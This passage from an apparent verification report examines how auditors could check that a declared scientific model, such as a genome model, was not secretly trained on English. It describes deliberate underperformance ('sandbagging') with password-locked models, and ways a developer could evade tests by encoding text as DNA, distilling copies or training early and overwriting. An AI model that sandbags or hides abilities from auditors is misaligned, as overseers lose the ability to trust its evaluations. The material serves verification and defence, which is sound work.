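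Even a comparison with unpublished drafts of the same work can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. "Harry Potter" would still be more predictable than "Leo Osborne" to a model that never trained on the novels, because so many websites mention him. This flaw is serious in a copyright case but would matter much less under a carve-out, since a protein model that predicts "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne" has trained on undeclared text of some kind.

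Planted records, or canaries, are one solution. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later, a tester compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on the alternatives. If the model has no connection with the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. The chance that it ranks among the lowest k of N possible numbers is therefore at most

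k / N

and the tester can set this as low as it likes. The random shuffle plays the same part in Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order. But canaries only work if someone planted them before the prover collected the text, and a careful prover would strip out random strings.

Random inclusion, as in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, also provides a sound comparison. A verifier could require the prover to set aside 2,000 declared records and train on a random half of them. The verifier could then use the omitted half to see how the model treats similar records it has not trained on. This would help confirm that the model came from the declared data and show how sensitive the tests are. It would not provide the same comparison for undeclared text, because the prover would not submit that text for random selection.

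Unlike a copyright owner, a verifier of a declared run knows exactly what data the prover claims to have trained on, so it can train a reference model on those data alone. A full-size reference model would take as much compute as the original run. For the genome example, a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would take 1% of the compute, or 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, but might behave differently from the full-size one.

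Statisticians can also limit the expected share of false accusations among all accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do this on top of existing tests. Such limits can leave very few documents to report. When Banaei and colleagues applied a standard 5% limit to a pool in which half the documents were training records, their simpler test identified none of the 4,832, and the refined one identified about 54.

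### Dataset inference

Weak evidence about single records can add up to strong evidence about a large set. Maini and colleagues' dataset inference method for language models compares a suspect set with records of the same kind that the developer could not have trained on. The tester divides both sets in two, calculates 52 membership scores for every record in the first halves, and fits a formula that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two sets. The tester then applies the formula to the second halves and calculates a p-value for the difference between the two sets.

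Maini and colleagues tried this on 20 parts of the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models. For the 12-billion-parameter model, 1,000 records per set were enough to give a p-value below 0.1 for every part and below 10⁻³⁰ for many. When they compared two sets that the model had not trained on, the p-value was always above 0.1. But 0.1 is a lenient threshold, since a verifier that used it to test 20 suspected sources would expect two false alarms from an honest prover.

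The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how much pooling can help. With 13 matched pairs of documents, they had an 80% chance of detecting the training at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier public checkpoint.

The method assumes that the suspect and held-out records come from the same distribution, which is hard to arrange. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled a single blogger's posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them, and ran dataset inference on others that the model had never trained on. The method wrongly identified these other posts as training data in all five versions of the test, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, which was enough to make the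 suspect and held-out posts differ. Similarly, when Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with posts from a question-and-answer website, they wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

Zhao, Maini and their co-authors proposed generating the held-out set with another language model and correcting for the differences between real and generated text. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this method and the original on four parts of the Pile, with only 2,000 documents from each. The original method, using real held-out documents, was right in 28 of 32 cases, while the version with generated documents was right in 12. The original's four errors were failures to detect training on web pages, one for each model size. Across all their experiments, which included a third method and models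 with up to 27 billion parameters, 201 of 335 results were correct.

A verifier could use dataset inference to check for a few likely sources, such as Wikipedia or public computer code. This would not help if the prover had used a private collection of text.

### Comparing English with shuffled English

The verifier of a narrow model can run a simpler test of whether the model has learned any English. A model trained only on proteins should predict an English passage about as poorly as the same letters in random order, because it hasn't learned the patterns of English. A model trained on English should predict the original passage much better than the shuffled one.

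For a passage x, the verifier makes many shuffled copies and calculates the gap

G(x) = average loss on the shuffled copies − loss on x

Shuffling keeps the number of each letter the same, so letter frequencies alone can't explain the gap. The passages can again be new news reports, because the test measures whether the model has learned the language, not whether it has memorized a document.

The gap may still be slightly above zero for an honest model. English repeats words, and shuffling breaks up the repetitions. A model that has learned to look up earlier material, as Evo 2 did with random strings of DNA, can predict the second appearance of a word from the first without knowing the language. The verifier therefore needs a reference model trained with the same code on the declared data alone, and subtracts its gap:

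excess = G for the tested model − G for the reference model

The figures below are invented, for models that predict one letter at a time:

| Model | Loss on English | Loss on shuffled English | Gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, declared proteins only | 3.20 | 3.23 | 0.03 | |
| Honest prover's model | 3.21 | 3.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Model with a little undeclared English | 3.12 | 3.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

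Suppose the excess varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 400 passages then has a standard error of 0.2 / √400 = 0.01, so an average excess of 0.07 is seven standard errors above zero. For a model that had learned English well, the excess would be more than 2.

The standard error measures only the uncertainty from the choice of passages. Two honest training runs may also differ, especially on material unlike anything in their data. Banaei and colleagues found almost no average difference between two official runs on ordinary documents, but the scores for random tokens and model-written text were unstable. The verifier should train several reference models and measure how much the gap varies between them. If five of them had gaps between 0.02 and 0.04, a gap of 0.10 would be hard to explain as variation between honest runs.

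The case for this test rests on reasoning about how such models learn, and a verifier would have to measure its error rates on real scientific models before relying on it. Banaei and colleagues provide some indirect support. About 61 million of the tokens they inserted came from scientific papers. Papers that were not in the training data also became easier to predict, with their average loss falling by 0.042 per token, nearly twice the additional effect of training on a paper itself. The shuffled-text test relies on this spillover, in which training on some texts makes other texts of the same kind more predictable. The same effect is a problem for membership tests because it makes unused papers look like training data.

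The test can also work without access to the weights. In the proof system that Liang and colleagues describe, the auditor can ask for the difference in a committed model's average loss between two sets of passages, which could be English passages and their shuffled copies.

### Innocent explanations

Scientific databases contain a lot of English. Protein entries include names, species and descriptions of what the protein does, and a faulty preprocessing script could leave large amounts of this text in the training data. If the description line above each sequence in UniRef50 averages 100 characters, the 60 million lines contain 6 billion characters, a third of the number of amino acids in the sequences. Developers may also include text deliberately, as Evo 2's did with organism names.

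The verifier can separate these cases by testing several kinds of text. A model that trained on stray annotations should do better than the reference model on species names and phrases such as "membrane protein", and perhaps on scientific abstracts, but its advantage should be much smaller on news reports, conversations or computer code. If the annotations are in the committed dataset, the reference model will have trained on them too, and the advantage should disappear. If they are not, a prover that blames them is admitting that its declaration was incomplete.

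### How much text it takes

The 90 billion tokens of English in the genome example should be easy to detect if the verifier tests the right format. That is about ten times the text Choi and colleagues used to train their GPT-2 model from scratch.

The lower limit is much less certain. The 61 million tokens of scientific papers in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues made up 0.12% of that stage of training. In the genome run, 0.12% would be 11 billion tokens, while 61 million tokens would be 0.0007%. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters more. It also used a model that had already been trained on English, and the first few million words might make a bigger difference to a model that had not.

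Text is also harder to detect when it comes early in training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. A prover could hide its text by putting it near the start of a run and then training on trillions of tokens of DNA, although this would also erase much of what it wanted the model to learn. Ordinary post-training is less effective at hiding text. After OLMo's full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

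A small, specialised dataset is the hardest to detect. A few thousand examples of one dangerous task might have little effect on the model's performance on newspaper English, and the verifier would have to guess the subject to choose test passages that would reveal it.

### Paraphrased, generated and encoded text

A prover could paraphrase its text before training to defeat membership tests on the originals. Banaei and colleagues tested a milder change by training on the source files of scientific papers and testing on text extracted from the PDFs. The trace of training was about 35% as large as when they tested on the source files. Rewording changes text more than reformatting does, so it would probably weaken the trace further. However, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that these tests often misidentify close neighbours of training records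 as training records, so a test might still flag the original. Paraphrasing should make little difference to the shuffled-text comparison, since a model can learn English from reworded text too.

Machine-generated text causes a different error. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found that membership tests wrongly identify it as training data, even when it was written by a model other than the one being tested. A verifier should therefore be careful about using generated passages as suspect or held-out records. Generated text is safer in the shuffled-text test, because a model that hasn't learned English should not predict it unusually well, but human-written passages are still better.

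Encoding is a more serious problem for the shuffled-text test. If the prover wrote each byte of English as four DNA letters, the verifier would have to encode its test passages in the same way. The verifier could try all 24 ways of assigning the four letters to the four pairs of bits, but the prover could first use a secret table to replace each byte value with another. The model could learn the language just as well, and there are far too many tables for the verifier to try.

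The verifier might find such a code by having the model generate sequences without a prompt. If 1% of the training data was encoded English, roughly 1% of the generated sequences should be too, so a sample of 300 would probably include at least one. An analyst could look for stretches whose statistics don't resemble any genome's. If the code is a fixed substitution, it is easy to break with enough text.

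If a prover had trained the finished model to predict and generate English badly, neither the shuffled-text test nor the generated samples would expose this. The verifier would then have to try to elicit the model's hidden ability in English.

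## Testing what the model can do

If a declared protein model can translate French, the declaration is false, because the model could not have learned French from protein sequences. Similarly, suppose a weather model's declared data end in 2018, and the verifier gives it the state of the atmosphere on 1 January 2022. If the model reproduces the real storms of that March, it must have trained on records from 2022, because nobody can forecast individual storms more than a few weeks ahead.

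A surprising ability does not show which of the five claims is false. The prover may have added undeclared text, disguised text as scientific data, or started from an existing language model. The ability also does not prove that the prover lied, since careless record-keeping can have the same result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a language model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff date its developer states.

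### Why a missing ability proves less

A verifier can express the strength of a test result as a ratio:

odds of undeclared training after the test = odds before × P(result if there was undeclared training) / P(result if there was not)

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover used undeclared English. Suppose also that a cheating prover hides the model's English ability half the time, and that an honest prover's model appears to have this ability once in a thousand tests. Finding the ability is then 500 times as likely if the prover cheated (50% / 0.1%), so it raises the verifier's estimate from 10% to about 98%. Finding nothing is about half as likely if the prover cheated (50% / 99.9%), so it lowers the estimate only to about 5%.

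A negative result is more informative when a capability is harder to hide, so the verifier should use tests that a prover would struggle to defeat. However, these tests take more work and require more access to the model.

### Loss on text and code

The easiest test is to measure the model's loss on material it should know nothing about. The comparison between English and shuffled English also works for computer code, and the verifier doesn't need the weights if the prover supplies the kind of proof Liang and colleagues describe. To compare models with different tokenizers, the verifier can convert the loss to bits per byte:

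bits per byte = total loss on the passage / (ln 2 × length of the passage in bytes)

A model that guesses equally among all 256 bytes scores 8.

Language models trained only on old books show how well such tests work, because their developers declare, much as a prover would, that the data contain nothing written after a certain year. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its loss on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The loss was higher for events after 1913, as expected, whereas a modern model's loss stayed about the same across the whole period. But the training data also contained some later text, which the average loss did not reveal.

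### Direct tasks

Luo and colleagues found the leak by asking the model about individual events. One version of the model correctly answered about seven of 1,168 questions on events after 1913 under lenient marking, and one under strict marking. They traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals in the training data that the library catalogue had dated by the year each series began.

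*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a similar leak in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Although the data was filtered for anachronisms, the model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president.

Questions like these can reveal a leak only if the model can also recall events from its own period. Another model in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, gave no correct answers about later events. Under strict marking, it gave none about its own period either, so its failure on later events is weak evidence that its training data contained no later texts.

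A protein model can't hold a conversation, so the verifier would have to test its knowledge through its predictions. For example, the verifier could check whether the model gives a higher probability to "The capital of France is Paris" than to the same sentence with "Rome", and repeat this for thousands of facts. A reference model trained on the declared data would show how often the true version gets the higher probability for reasons other than knowledge, such as the frequency of its letters.

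Multiple-choice questions need similar care. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of language models trained without text on dangerous biology, found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used test with four options per question. A model that knows no biology could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Probes

A model may represent information that it doesn't use in its output. Testers can look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They record the activations for many labelled inputs and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the label from the activations.

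A verifier could look for English in a protein model by recording its activations on a list of words and fitting a probe to separate animals from tools. If the probe was fitted on words like "horse" and "hammer", the verifier would test it on new words such as "goat" and "chisel". A model that has never trained on English should not represent "goat" more like "horse" than like "hammer", so the probe should do no better than chance. The verifier should run the same test on the reference model, in case spelling alone lets the probe separate the words.

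No published study appears to have tried this on a scientific model. In language models, probes have given useful but unreliable evidence. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used probes for deception to look for models hiding their abilities. The probes correctly gave high scores to one such model across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the opposing team had trained into some models to cause false alarms.

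### Fine-tuning and the head start

Fine-tuning is the most demanding test and the hardest to defeat. The verifier trains the audited model on a small sample of English and measures how quickly it learns. Any model will learn something from the sample, so the verifier does the same with a control model that has the same architecture but has trained only on the declared data. Both models get the same passages in the same order, and the verifier regularly measures their loss on other English text. The head start is

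tokens the control needs to reach a given loss / tokens the audited model needs to reach it.

The losses below are invented, for models that predict one byte at a time:

| English tokens used in fine-tuning | Control | Honest model | Model with hidden English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

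The three models look the same before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the control needs 10 million tokens to reach a loss of 1.6, while the third model needs 100,000, which is 100 times fewer.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a very similar experiment. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the second one's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. A loss test on Korean would not have revealed the first model's earlier Korean training. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the first model learned it much faster at each of the several learning rates they tried.

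*Deep Ignorance* provides evidence from a more realistic setting. Models that had never trained on the dangerous biology stayed weak at it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. Models that had trained on the biology and then had the knowledge suppressed recovered it quickly, even when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back material that unlearning was meant to remove.

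This suggests that a verifier could also fine-tune the audited model on cookery books and then test it on history. If the model does much better than the control on facts that aren't in the cookery books, it must have learned them earlier.

Without a control, the test can be badly misleading. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on questions about invented authors. Its score also rose on questions about other invented authors, although it had never trained on anything about them, apparently because it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written. Feng, Xu and colleagues also found that suppressed knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the data used to suppress it. A verifier should therefore try several formats, including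 plain text, capitals and English encoded as DNA.

### Limits of the fine-tuning test

Training the control takes most of the compute. Fine-tuning the 40-billion-parameter genome model on 10 million tokens takes only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the original run. A control smaller than the audited model would save compute, as with the reference models for membership tests, but it might learn English more slowly because it is smaller. The verifier could train controls of several small sizes and extrapolate, though no one has tested how accurate this would be. Evo 2 could serve as a full-size control for a genome model, but the verifier would then have to trust the Arc Institute's account of its training data.

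The verifier should also train a few small models on the declared data plus 1% English, to learn how large a head start that much English gives. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, Korean made up half of the training data. A much smaller share might give a head start too small to measure.

Some models that were trained on a type of data and then made to forget it relearn it no faster than models that never saw it. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had been made to forget one category of image with generators that had never trained on it. The generators with earlier exposure learned the category faster than the others when the images were photographs of faces, but more slowly when they were handwritten digits.

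A prover can also remove the head start deliberately. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy the outputs of a model whose Korean they had suppressed. The copy learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never trained on it. Such a copy would let a prover pass the fine-tuning test, but it lacks the hidden ability, so the prover would have to keep the original model. Replay would also expose the copy, because its weights did not come from the declared data and objective.

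### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance in tests "sandbagging". A prover could train a model to sandbag by teaching it to give poor answers unless the prompt contains a secret password.

Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, measured how well auditors can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password. A second team spent 160 hours trying to identify those two by reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three that did not underperform. The model that was hardest to detect had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

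The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They trained each model on a single correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model. This fully restored the hidden ability wherever they tried it, but they ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks on which one model was underperforming. Two of their five final classifications were correct. After the exercise, the researchers found that a single demonstration would have raised that model's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points.

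The same training also raised an honest model's score by 10 points on one task, and the auditors continued to suspect that model. The training had a similar effect on a model they knew to be honest, which made them trust the method less. Removing underperformance was therefore easier than proving it had been there. For a carve-out, the verifier only needs to show that the restored ability could not have come from the declared data, not that the model was underperforming. One demonstration can't teach English to a protein model, though it may bring out chemistry knowledge that a language model already has.

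The verifier must still guess which ability to look for. The model that underperformed only on hacking tasks did not regain its hacking ability when it was trained on other tasks. The researchers also caution that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

Other methods have been less successful. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever was holding the models back. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models underperformed and 4% on tasks where they did not, a difference too small to be reliable.

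Another idea, from clinical psychology, is to look for scores worse than guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer by guessing is about 0.01%, so such a low score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models told to underperform. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 cases produced a score significantly below chance. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer.

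Some tasks seem harder to fail on purpose than others. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning stated an intention to underperform but which still produced correct code. Those models were responding to prompts, however, and a prover could instead train a model to write bad code.

### Abilities that come from scientific data

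An inspector can also make the opposite mistake and treat an ability as evidence of language training when it came from the declared data. The clearest example is in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from examples in its input and applies it to a new case without any change to its weights. Researchers first studied it in large language models, and some attributed it to special properties of human language.

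In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo 2 could do the same. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit, and encoded the bits as DNA letters. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, the input 01011100 becomes ACACCCAA, and flipping every bit gives CACAAACC. The model received 1 to 128 such pairs, separated by a third letter, followed by a new input. Its answer counted as correct only if all eight letters were right. The researchers chose new letters at random for each trial and gave the same problems to Qwen3 language models, with digits in place of DNA letters.

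Evo 2's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the 7-billion and 40-billion-parameter versions both got more than 40% of the answers right, compared with about 35% for the largest Qwen3 model tested, which has 14 billion parameters. Repeating the most common output in the examples did much worse and did not improve with more examples.

The experiment shows that a model can acquire in-context learning from DNA, so an inspector who took this ability for a sign of language training would wrongly accuse an honest developer of a DNA model. It doesn't show that Evo 2 is better at in-context learning than a language model. Breslow and colleagues note that long strings of a few repeated symbols are much more like Evo 2's training data than Qwen3's. Qwen3 did poorly even at copying the input unchanged, which it does easily when the examples use a familiar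 layout.

The prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Levine and colleagues gave their pre-1931 models several Python programs as examples, then asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few, although Python did not exist until decades after their data ended. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the model reversed a function that shifted letters five places along the alphabet by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models in *Deep Ignorance* that had never trained on the dangerous biology could also answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

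Facts and vocabulary are better evidence of what a model was trained on than general skills are. A model might learn to copy, count or recognise patterns from any large body of structured data, but it can't work out from DNA that Paris is the capital of France. When the verifier tests a skill, it should give the control the same test.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. This could help when a prover has trained a model to hide an ability, because the parts of the model that implement the ability may still be active.

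In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier tokens. They gave four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. In each condition, they measured which heads' activations rose and fell together and used these links to sort the heads into groups. The links within groups were weaker when the models underperformed. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links restored part of the hidden performance in all four models, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were told to answer correctly.

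To choose the heads, the researchers needed to observe each model both answering honestly and underperforming. A verifier that doesn't know the prover's password has no honest answers to compare. Many scientific models also have few attention heads or none.

Sparse autoencoders don't require such a comparison. They break a model's activations into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs, and researchers label the features by looking at those inputs. In a genome model, a feature that responded to words for food in several languages would be strong evidence of training on undeclared text. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on their two underperforming models after the exercise and found suspicious features, including one related to giving incorrect information. But the most active feature in the original, honest model concerned refusing unethical requests, which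 an auditor might also have found suspicious. The researchers could not agree on how much the method would have helped.

For now, interpretability is best used to decide what to investigate. If a feature or probe suggests that a protein model has learned some English, the verifier can then fine-tune the model, which gives a result that is easier to check. Progress in interpretability may also help provers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could use its account of underperformance to train models that resist being unlocked.

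### Testing during the run

All of these tests work on intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model. If the first checkpoint can already predict English text well, the run did not start from random weights. If a tested ability appears suddenly between two later checkpoints, the verifier knows which steps to replay. Early checkpoints may also reveal text that later ones can no longer reproduce. If the prover suppressed the ability at the end of training, checkpoints saved before then would still have it.

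Simple tests take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. Measuring the loss on a million tokens at each of the genome run's 5,000 checkpoints would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the run's compute. Fine-tuning takes more work, so the verifier might use it on a few dozen checkpoints, chosen at random after the prover has committed to all of them. To pass, a prover training an undeclared ability would have to keep it hidden throughout the run. That would take extra training steps, which would not match the declared data and objective if the verifier replayed them.

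## Documents, staff and inspections as evidence of purpose

Replay and model tests concern what a training run did, but a carve-out also depends on the run's purpose, which is what the developer wants the model for. The purpose is different from the run's objective, which is the quantity that the training program is designed to reduce. An inspector can find the objective in the code.

The same training objective can serve several purposes. A hospital could use a genome model to interpret mutations, and a weapons laboratory could use the same model to alter a virus. An AI company might train it to test a new method on DNA before using it on language. The code, data and weights could be identical in all three cases, so no test of the weights can reveal the purpose. The verifier has to study the people and organisations involved in the run, and the records they keep.

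### Records and what it costs to fake them

A real scientific project produces a lot of paperwork that isn't written for inspectors. The costs in this table are rough judgements for a company acting alone, and they would be lower for a state that controls funders, suppliers and universities.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan | Very low | Its date, and the jobs the cluster later ran |
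| Grant and ethics approvals | High, unless the prover controls the funder or ethics board | The funder's and board's own files |
| Data licences | Moderate, because a second party has to sign | The licensor's copy, payments, the committed dataset |
| Purchase orders | Moderate | Suppliers' invoices, customs records, goods on site |
| Experiment logs | High if they have to match saved checkpoints | Replayed steps, the cluster's job schedule |
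| Version histories | Low, unless outsiders hold earlier hashes | Those hashes, and the code used in replay |
| Publications | High if other laboratories can repeat the results | Reviewers, repeat experiments, the model itself |
| Named domain experts | Moderate | Earlier publications, separate interviews |
| Laboratory partners | High | Visits, orders for materials, test results |
| Release plans | Very low | Contracts with users, and what the developer later releases |

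A research plan is stronger evidence of purpose if the verifier receives it before the run, because the prover can't then adapt it to what the run did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests registering plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations. Registration would also leave a deliberate violator with fewer excuses.

Version histories need similar protection. Developers usually keep code in a system such as Git, which stores each change with its author and date. But the author's computer supplies the date, and anyone who controls the repository can rewrite the history. If the prover sends the verifier a hash of the history every week, the verifier can detect any later change to the entries already hashed.

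Experiment logs may be the most revealing of these records, because a team measures what it wants to improve. Developers of a genome model would test its checkpoints on tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. If the logs include regular tests on programming puzzles, the team has some interest in programming, regardless of the purpose stated in its research plan.

A laboratory can sign a letter of support with almost no effort, but a working partnership is hard to fake. For example, a partner that will make and test 200 proteins designed by the model needs equipment, trained staff and a steady supply of chemicals, all of which an inspector can see.

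### Comparing independent records

The verifier learns more by comparing records than by reading each one alone. Suppose a sequencing company's invoices cover 10,000 samples, but the AI developer's dataset attributes 50,000 genomes to that company. Even if both records look genuine, the developer has to explain the other 40,000 genomes.

Agreement between records is much stronger evidence if different people would have had to forge them. Suppose a forged record passes inspection 70% of the time. If the verifier examines eight forged records and the results are independent, the chance that all eight pass is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If one office wrote all eight from the same script, that chance could be close to 70%.

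People who don't answer to the prover therefore hold the best records for comparison. Chip exporters could supply some of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check who buys exported AI chips and whether anyone uses them for prohibited purposes. It considers methods that the US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could be using within about a year. A verifier could compare what a developer told its chip supplier with what it declared under the carve-out.

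### The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms control has dealt with this problem before, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a complete list of substances. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

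The second condition lets inspectors test the first. They can't observe what a factory owner intends, but they can work out how much thiodiglycol an ink factory of a given size would use. The treaty also bars any country from holding more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, even for permitted research.

A carve-out could use the same two conditions. For the genome run, the types would include the data, the evaluation tasks and the skills of the staff. The quantities would include the parameter count and the compute, which the verifier can compare with the dataset's size. The prover would have to explain anything that didn't fit. A fixed limit on compute would apply however good the explanation was.

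Under the Convention, states declare relevant activities, and inspectors may examine a site's records and interview its staff. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But as Scher notes, no member has ever requested one, so the Convention is weak evidence that such inspections would work between rivals.

### Growth media in Iraq

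The best-known case of a quantity test exposing a false purpose is in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq maintained that its biological work had been a small military research programme that had ten staff and had produced ten papers.

According to the British Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM reviewed the whole biological file in autumn 1994 and tried to match the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired to their known uses. Growth media are nutrient mixtures for growing bacteria. Hospitals use them to identify infections, but a weapons plant can use them to grow anthrax. In December, UNSCOM asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA relayed a newspaper report that Israel had supplied copies of records showing that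 Oxoid, a British company, had sold 10 tons of media.

Iraq said that it had bought the media for hospital laboratories. UNSCOM's April 1995 report, published by the United Nations (1995), compared that explanation with the imports:

| | Hospital use | Imports in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | Many | A few, suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria |

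At 200 kg a year, the hospitals would have needed 195 years to use up the imports, and the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. The large drums were also unsuitable for hospitals, because media spoil quickly once opened. The shipment lacked the types that hospitals used most.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. But the health ministry had kept buying normal amounts through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two media only months after the other importer had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same ones. The other importer belonged to the ministry responsible for military industry, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat*.

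UNSCOM could find only about 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the media and the paperwork. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not replaced the destroyed media from its large remaining stock. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

The buildings didn't fit their declared purpose either. Iraq described its Al Hakam plant as a producer of animal feed, but the original design included costly air filters suited to work with infectious material. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of another building there, Iraq said the page was lost. Iraq had also falsified the certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, by naming a different site and operator.

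UNSCOM had found no weapon, but in a United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* of 20 June 1995 it concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used at least some of the materials to make biological agents. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account of the inspections, at least two members of the Security Council had begun to press for an end to sanctions in March 1995, but the growth-media findings convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

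On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had run many of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan. On 17 August, Iraq withdrew the declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM recovered a large cache of documents on 20 August. The October United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives this sequence and Iraq's revised production figures, which include 8,425 litres of anthrax at Al Hakam in 1990.

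The mismatch in quantities therefore helped to reveal Iraq's offensive programme, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only after a senior insider defected. The material balance also became less useful once Iraq knew what the inspectors were adding up. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production and consumption figures in its July draft to account for the missing media. In January 1999, a United Nations (1999) report still found no firm basis for either side of a biological balance.

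### Where data and software differ

Counting purchases of data would catch only a careless prover. Unlike a drum of growth medium, which can be used only once, a dataset can be reused or copied without a supplier noticing. Often there is no supplier, because anyone can download billions of words of public text. Chip-hours are closer to growth medium, since a chip can't use the same hour twice, and a compute balance relies on this. Paid work also leaves records with outside parties. If the developer of a genome model paid hundreds of programmers to write example answers, the invoices would be hard to reconcile with the model's declared purpose.

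It was also fairly clear how much growth medium a hospital needed. Nobody has comparable figures for most scientific models, and what a legitimate model needs can change quickly, as it did between Evo 1 and Evo 2.

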